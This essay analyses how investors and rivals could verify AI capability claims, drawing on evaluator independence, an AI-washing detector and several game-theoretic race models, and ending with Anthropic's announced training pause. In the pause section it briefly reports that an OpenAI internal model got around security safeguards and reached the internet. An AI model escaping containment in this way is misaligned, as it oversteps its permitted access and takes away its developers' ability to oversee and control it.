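These evaluators mostly study whether models are safe, while investors also need to know whether customers will pay for them and whether competitors can match them. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, the models outsiders know least about. A developer could let large investors read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI already plans to give Transluce's full findings to a safety committee of its foundation's board.

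Developers would also have to make clearer claims. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that they rarely make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. She thinks discussions about auditing them have moved faster than the science. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove, as auditors do in other industries. Investors could use the same method for capability claims, starting with a measurable statement like Quaymark's.

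Paying evaluators without compromising their independence is harder. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer the money to come from a shared pool or from governments. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluator that does so much other business with a developer has reason to avoid offending it.

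Evaluators may be too close to developers even when developers don't pay them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that these ties haven't kept it from speaking up, though it might have been harsher without them. Mowshowitz raises a similar concern about Goodfire, whose work for OpenAI looks to him like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

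Transluce is accepting only computing and workspace from OpenAI, so it needs money from elsewhere. A small charge on every funding round could pay for independent tests without leaving the cost to one company or investor. A charge of 0.05% on the $258.7 billion that AI companies raised from venture investors in 2025 would have brought in about $129 million. Quaymark would owe $10,000 on a $20 million round, enough to pay an expert to mark 400 declarations at $25 each.

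### Can software detect AI washing?

Searching for companies with suspicious AI claims by computer can cost much less than having engineers test them. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) presents a system that extracts AI claims from companies' reports and compares them with the companies' images and video. The system also looks for signs of real AI work, such as patents, job advertisements, research spending and computing purchases. The data contain 88,412 quarterly observations of 4,892 listed Chinese companies from 2019 to mid-2025.

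The system found 87.4% of the cases labeled as AI washing in data from 2024 and 2025, and 89.1% of its alarms were correct. It also found 89.1% of 1,247 cases that the Chinese securities regulator had confirmed. In a trial with 14 regulatory analysts, its reports cut review time per case by 43%.

The labels make the first results look better than they are. The researchers labeled companies as candidates for AI washing if they talked about AI much more than similar companies but invested much less in it. The system then used data on both talk and investment, so it may partly have rediscovered the labeling rule. The regulator's cases are a better test because they come from outside the study, but regulators may also first notice the companies with the most obvious mismatch between talk and investment.

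If fraud is rare among startups, the system would raise many false alarms. Wen and Guo's figures imply that it wrongly flags about 1.5% of honest cases, assuming the test data contained the same share of AI washing as the full set (12.4%). If four of 1,000 startups had committed product fraud, the system would flag three or four of them and about 15 companies that had not. Many more startups may exaggerate without committing fraud, in which case some of those 15 alarms would still be useful.

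Startups also publish much less than listed companies, and the available signs can mislead. An honest company that rents a good model may have no patents and few AI researchers, so its claims would look suspicious. Nate bought AI technology and hired data scientists, so it would have looked serious about AI.

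## Would verified claims slow the race?

If investors could reliably tell true claims from false ones, founders like Quaymark's would gain little by lying. But frontier developers might not slow down. They would know more about one another's progress, and a developer may hurry more when it learns that a rival's breakthrough is real than when it suspects a bluff.

### How accurate information can raise the danger

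Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed:

*score = capability − safety*

The team with the highest score always wins. Safety runs from 0 to 1 and is the winner's chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one. The model includes "enmity", which measures how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

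Suppose Alder and Birch have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Alder's capability is 1.9 and Birch's is 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, Alder thinks it is probably ahead and can keep its safety level at 0.95, which leaves a 5% risk of disaster. If both capabilities become public, Alder realizes that Birch could score 1.7 by abandoning safety. Alder then has to cut its own safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 80%.

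Information can also make a race safer. If Alder's capability is 1.2 and Birch's is 0.1, Alder takes a 40% risk when it can't see how far behind Birch is, and no risk when it can.

The next table shows the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated with the model's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities they might have. When the highest possible capability is lower, cutting safety has a greater effect on who wins.

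| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Reliable public tests would move developers from the fourth column to the fifth, which raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third. Nobody lies in this model, but if everyone ignores a claim, developers are in the same position as if nobody had made it.

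### How much does luck matter?

Alder cuts safety so sharply because even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption. In its model, the leader's chance of winning depends on the size of its lead and on "decisiveness", which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

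In their main example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning, and two evenly matched teams that can see each other's capabilities soon stop cutting it. A weak team that can't see its rival's capabilities keeps taking risks because it assumes it is behind. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

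Frontier developers often overtake one another within months, which suggests that a small lead is not yet decisive. A small lead could become permanent if AI starts improving itself fast enough. Developers who expect this have reason to treat the race as decisive already.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two Soviet announcements from 1957. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was a real achievement that anyone could verify, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

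So the Americans sped up after both a bluff and a proven success. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of the missile claim might have discouraged the United States from racing. That is hard to believe, since a government certain it faced hundreds of enemy missiles might have built its own missiles even faster.

### True news can speed up a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability in its own model. The laboratory can warn the people who would defend against the danger, but the warning also gives a rival some evidence that the laboratory has made progress.

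In Ding's numerical example, speeding up adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the laboratory has reached a new milestone, and nothing if it hasn't. Either way, speeding up also subtracts 3 from the payoff, or 6 once the rival knows that the danger is real. A rival that knows about the danger therefore speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory has reached the milestone.

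Of the laboratories with dangerous findings, 70% have reached the milestone. If all of these laboratories had to publish their findings, the rival would speed up after every report. When warnings are voluntary, the laboratories that have reached the milestone stay silent more often, because they have more to lose if the rival chases them. Only 60% of the laboratories that issue a warning have then reached the milestone, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

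A verified capability claim with no danger attached would give the rival a stronger reason to speed up. The rival would know the milestone was real and would have no extra danger to count, so speeding up would bring it 7 instead of 4. All this assumes the rival can still catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too big, good news about the laboratory would discourage the rival instead.

Warnings can still make everyone safer, because defenders can fix the problem. Ding finds that warnings reduce risk on balance when the laboratory's only reward for giving them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Publicity weakens this guarantee, and so would investors who pay more for a company with an impressive verified finding. When Ding raises the laboratory's total reward for reporting from 4 to 7, the rival speeds up after every warning, and warnings increase the risk of an accident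 by 0.08 percentage points instead of reducing it by 0.02.

These numbers are invented, and real cases are harder to interpret. Ding says public records can't show whether Anthropic's Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI did report that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Because a rumor was enough to prompt this work, verification would have slowed OpenAI only if it had shown the rumor to be false.

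### When two firms can hold back together

Developers in these three models make a single choice about speed or safety, so none can punish a rival for breaking a promise to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI does at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

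The firms' willingness to hold back depends on the size of that risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and firms are *pacing* if they move no faster than safety does. If the risk, averaged in a particular way over a full-speed race, is below 0.5 per period, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may both pace or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, they can sustain pacing but not permanent racing.

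Hidden progress matters in the middle range because a firm can secretly race while its rival keeps pacing, and the rival notices only when the firm releases its model. The table below applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their example, with a constant risk of 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety.

| Periods before the rival notices | Value of cheating, if pacing is worth 100 |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 86 |
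| 0.3 | 95 |
| 0.61 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 |

A firm benefits from cheating if it can hide it for more than about 0.61 periods. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for evaluators like METR, which could report on internal models before release.

This result seems to contradict the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in public information, but the firms use the information differently. In a race with one decision, Alder can use what it learns about Birch only to stay ahead. When decisions repeat, each firm can also use what it learns to check that the other is keeping its word.

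Transparency doesn't always prevent a race. Firms that think the risk is low will race even if they know each other's capabilities, and firms that think it is moderate may still race because each expects the other to. The model also assumes that both firms agree on the risk. If Alder puts it at 0.9 and Birch at 0.2, accurate reports of each other's capabilities won't persuade Birch to wait.

### Where would the money go?

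Accurate claims would also change who gets funded. Under the assumption used in an earlier calculation, false claims misdirected $7 billion in smaller AI rounds. If investors instead gave all of that money to frontier developers for chips, it would add about 5% to the $145 billion that Microsoft and Meta were planning to spend as of early 2025.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that a laboratory has to quadruple its research computing to double the pace of its research. On that assumption, 5% more computing would make research about 2.4% faster. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers also need chips to serve customers.

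If the $7 billion left AI altogether, frontier developers would lose about $2.3 billion in revenue, the third that startups would have spent on renting models. If the money went to honest startups instead, they would probably rent models too, and frontier developers' revenue would change little.

Verification could also increase total investment in AI, because reliable tests would reduce the adverse selection that keeps some strong companies from selling shares. Anthropic had little need of such tests to raise money. Its share offering in November raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

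Exposing a frontier developer's false claim would matter more, because it could change how close the race is. If Alder is again at 1.9 and Birch at 1.7, with both capabilities public, the risk of disaster is 80%. It would fall to 70% if the exposed company's investors switched to Alder and raised its capability by 0.1, and rise to 90% if they switched to Birch instead. But Armstrong and colleagues treat only a lack of safety as dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, money for the leader could increase the risk by pushing the most advanced AI further ahead of safety.

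### Should rivals see the results?

An investor can check a claim by testing the AI model under a confidentiality agreement, which keeps the result from competitors. Ding's model suggests that confidentiality can help. When laboratories can also warn defenders privately, some of the advanced ones do, and the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%. Accident risk then falls by more than six times as much.

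Ding assumes that the rival never learns of the private reports. Reports to investors are more likely to leak, since some investors own shares in several AI companies. If rivals know that an investor tests models strictly, they can also infer from a high price or a large investment that the model passed. Rivals may therefore learn that a system works even if private testing hides how it works.

At the other extreme, Gan imagines every laboratory publishing its findings immediately. None could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this, because laboratories publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

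In Gan's model, audits slow the race much less if laboratories remain free to choose their speed. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit.

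Audits could still make the race safer without slowing it. If every laboratory had to use 25% of its computing for safety, Gan's probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, while the common rule would reduce it to 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages.

The best audience for a test therefore depends on the claim.

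| Verified claim | If only investors see the result | If rivals see it too |
|---|---|---|
| "This is now possible" | Money goes to a real advance; rivals may still guess | Rivals know the work is worth copying |
| "We are ahead" | Investors can price the lead | A small lead may make rivals hurry; a large one may discourage them |
| "We have paused" | Investors learn about a possible cost | Rivals have more reason to wait as well |

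### Could rivals check Anthropic's pause?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic evidently did not need proof that its rivals were waiting before it briefly delayed its own training.

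It is less clear whether the break led anyone else to wait. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. That delay was a response to OpenAI's own incident and came two months before Amodei's announcement. On the day of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz mentions no matching delay.

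A rival can't tell from Anthropic's products whether the company has kept its word, because developers train models long before they release them. But a large training run uses many chips, so an evaluator with access to computing records could confirm that no such run had started, without revealing anything about what Anthropic's models can do. Lotz also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. That promise is harder to check, because it concerns how employees use a model inside the company.

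The need for checks grows with the length of the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety advances at half of AI's maximum speed, a firm that secretly races for six weeks gains a lead worth three weeks of full-speed work. A firm that does so for a year gains six months, more than the usual gap between the leading American companies.

Anthropic also has a legal reason to be truthful. Its shares began trading on November 19, and a false statement about the delay could be a material misstatement. But a court would probably rule on it years later, too late to affect this stage of the race.

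Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, one of the critics, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the technical and governance tools for a shared slowdown did not yet exist. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of improvised delays.

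Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that monitoring works in banking only because governments can punish banks. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly answers this objection, because the threat that a rival will resume racing is also a punishment. But that threat deters only firms that would rather slow down together than race.

Checks on American companies also leave out China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A slowdown that only American companies could verify might therefore last months, but not years, before a Chinese developer caught up.
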